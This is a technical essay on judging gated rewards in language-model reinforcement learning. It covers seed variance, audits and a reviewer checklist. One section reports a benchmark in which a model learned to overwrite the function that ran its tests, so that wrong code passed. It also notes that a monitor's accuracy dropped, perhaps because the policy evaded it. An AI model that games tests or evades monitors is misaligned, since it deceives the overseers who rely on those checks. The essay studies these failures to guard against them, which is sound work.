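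The full design takes 12 runs, with three random seeds for each version. Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement learning took about 8 hours on 32 GPUs, so 12 runs of that size would take about 3,070 GPU-hours. A designer without that much compute could run the comparison on a smaller model, although the result might not hold for the larger one.

### Why one seed is not enough

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Right Click, Wrong Box* how misleading a single run can be. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to click the screen element that an instruction describes. The usual *box reward* gives credit only for clicks inside one annotated box, but web pages often offer the same action in several places. On a code-hosting site, for instance, a commit's number and its message may open the same page.

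The *outcome reward* also credits clicks on any other element that has the same effect as the target. To find these elements, a program clicked about 1,000 points on each of 94 pages and recorded what happened. A third version, GUI-Libra, keeps the box reward but limits how far the policy can move and reduces some of the negative advantages.

All three versions used the same data in the same order, with the same settings. The researchers removed training items that the original model got right in all eight samples, because these would produce tied groups under any of the rewards. That left 1,589 items. They trained each version with three seeds, and each run took about an hour on eight GPUs.

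The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard benchmark with 1,272 items.

| Seed | Box reward | Outcome reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 79.95% | 81.37% | +1.42 |
| 43 | 81.29% | 81.05% | −0.24 |
| 44 | 80.19% | 78.77% | −1.42 |
| Mean | 80.48% | 80.40% | −0.08 |

The outcome reward is ahead by 18 items with seed 42 (p = 0.03 on a standard paired test) and behind by 18 items with seed 44 (p = 0.02). A researcher with only one of these seeds could have reported a significant result in either direction. The test checks only whether the two models trained with a given seed would also differ on other test items, not whether training them again would produce the same difference.

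Three seeds are too few to settle the question on this benchmark either. If each seed's difference counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −3.6 to +3.5 points. With this much variation, reliably detecting a true difference of one point would take nearly 20 seeds, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation.

Other test sets were less noisy. On new pages from the code-hosting site and on Mind2Web, a collection of real web pages, accuracy varied by less than a point between seeds. Three seeds were enough to show that the two rewards differed by at most about one point on these sets. Using a less noisy test set can therefore greatly reduce the number of training runs needed.

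Designers should also choose the main test before seeing any results. Yuan and colleagues wrote down in advance that they would judge the first run on new pages from the code-hosting site. On those pages, the model trained with the outcome reward scored 0.60 points lower than the one trained with the box reward. The gain on ScreenSpot-v2 was a side result, and they trained the other two seeds to check it. Averaged over those seeds, the models trained with the outcome reward scored 0.83 points lower on ScreenSpot-v2.

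The two rewards may have performed alike because they rarely gave different scores. Only 313 of the 1,589 training items had an equivalent element. On new items where several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing, every trained model already achieved the right effect. A gate can be similarly hard to evaluate if it changes the reward on very few rollouts. Finding no difference in performance is then weak evidence of how the gate would work with a policy that produces more invalid outputs.

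The benchmark's scoring also marks clicks on equivalent elements as wrong, an error that running more seeds would not remove. Yuan and colleagues estimate from a manual audit of rejected clicks that this error lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. Correcting for it cuts the gain with seed 42 from 1.42 to 0.70 points.

Hi-GAR's gate added 2.1 points of precision at 0.95 in a single comparison. I am more cautious about that gain because in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, changing only the seed moved accuracy with the outcome reward by 2.6 points. The tasks and training methods differ, so Hi-GAR's results may vary less between seeds, but only repeated runs could show that.

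#### Runs that either work or fail

The split between seeds was even sharper in a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 992 problems from LeetCode, a programming site, in an environment with a deliberate flaw that let the model's code overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. With GRPO and no intervention, it learned to exploit the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to new problems were wrong but passed the tests it had rewritten.

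The interventions included penalising rollouts that a monitor flagged, leaving flagged rollouts out of the update, and changing the prompt. The researchers used three seeds for each setting. In most runs, hacking either stayed near zero or rose to between 40% and 60%. When a language model was the monitor and the trainer left out flagged rollouts, two of the three runs failed.

An average across runs can hide this pattern. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the penalty reduced hacking to 15% on average, but only one of the three runs had learned to hack. Researchers who test a gate should report the result of every run as well as the average.

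The failed run also shows that a repair can fail by missing a small share of cases. An answer that hacked the tests earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. With a 90% chance of being caught, it earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer that didn't hack the tests. A gate that wrongly passes some degenerate outputs has the same weakness.

Such leaks may also grow during training. In the runs where the policy learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start of training to the end. These runs were too few to show whether the policy had learned to evade the monitor, but measuring a gate's accuracy only before training is clearly not enough.

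### What the training record cannot show

Better logging can't fully solve this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, examines what researchers can learn from training data alone about a verifier that accepts every correct output but may also accept some wrong ones. Its *training record* contains every prompt, output and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

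In the argument, two training runs have the same verifier, starting model and random choices. Every accepted output is correct in the first run, but some are wrong in the second. At each step, both runs sample the same outputs, receive the same verdicts and make the same update, so they start the next step with the same policy. Their records are therefore identical. An alarm based on the record must either go off in both runs, giving a false alarm in the first, or in neither, missing the errors in the second.

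Two more results follow from the same idea:

- Even if researchers know that some accepted outputs are wrong, the record can't guarantee that they will identify which ones.
- No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct outputs. If the correct and wrong outputs swapped roles, the record would stay the same, and the correction would suppress the correct ones.

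The first four measurements in the logging list all come from the training record. A steady pass rate of 95% could mean that the policy is good or that it has learned to fool the gate. The held-out score can help distinguish the two because it uses information from outside that record.

However, the theory rules out only guarantees that hold for every possible definition of correctness, and people usually know something about the task. For example, a designer who knows that a 3-unit-tall box is useless can learn a lot from seeing many slivers just above the threshold.

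#### Auditing a sample of outputs

An *audit* supplies the missing information by checking some outputs against a more reliable standard. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tested audits in the experiment mentioned earlier, where ordinary GRPO reinforced errors that the verifier accepted. The model had to replace six digits with six pairs of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

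At the start, accepted errors made up 39.1% of all outputs, or 56.2% of the accepted ones. The researchers used audit results to push the policy away from these errors during training:

| Training | Audits per run | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted outputs audited | about 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| A random quarter audited | about 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

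These figures are averages over five seeds. The experiment favoured audits because a program supplied perfect labels. In practice, an audit may require human judgment, and auditors will make mistakes. The researchers had also trained the half-billion-parameter model on examples of the error beforehand, so the error was common from the start.

Audit results can show how often the gate passes outputs it should reject, even if they are never used in training. If auditors check 100 randomly chosen passing outputs and find no bad ones, the true share of bad outputs among those that pass is probably below 3%.

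Auditors can also concentrate on suspicious outputs, as long as every passing output has some chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 outputs pass, and 100 of them are just above the threshold. The auditors check half of these and find 30 bad ones. They also check 5% of the other 900, or 45 outputs, and find one bad one. Dividing each count by the share checked gives an estimate of 30/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 80 bad outputs, or 8% of those that passed. Using the raw share from the audit, 31 of 95, would have given an estimate of 33%.

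The auditors should also check some outputs that the gate rejected. The theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output, but real gates do.

### A checklist for accepting a gated reward

The first four checks below help a reviewer judge whether the reward is safe to use, and the last four whether the gate improved it.

1. No invalid or useless output earns more than an honest but mediocre attempt, even if it only just passes the gate. Hi-GAR fails this check because of the sliver.
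2. The pass rate is high enough from the first steps that many groups contain at least two passing rollouts.
3. A held-out score that the reward does not use improves during training, or at least does not fall.
4. A random audit late in training finds few bad outputs that passed and few useful ones that the gate rejected. The designer sets both limits beforehand.
5. The comparison includes all four versions of the reward, with the same starting model, data and number of steps.
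6. The designer reports every seed, and the gate's advantage is larger than the variation between seeds would explain.
7. The gated reward beats the version without shaped terms. Otherwise, the designer should drop the partial credit.
8. The gated reward beats the reweighted version. Otherwise, a smaller weight is the simpler choice.

A reviewer should reject a reward that fails any of the first four checks. If it passes those but fails some of the others, or hasn't been put through them, it may still be fit for training, but the designer can't claim that the gate made it work.
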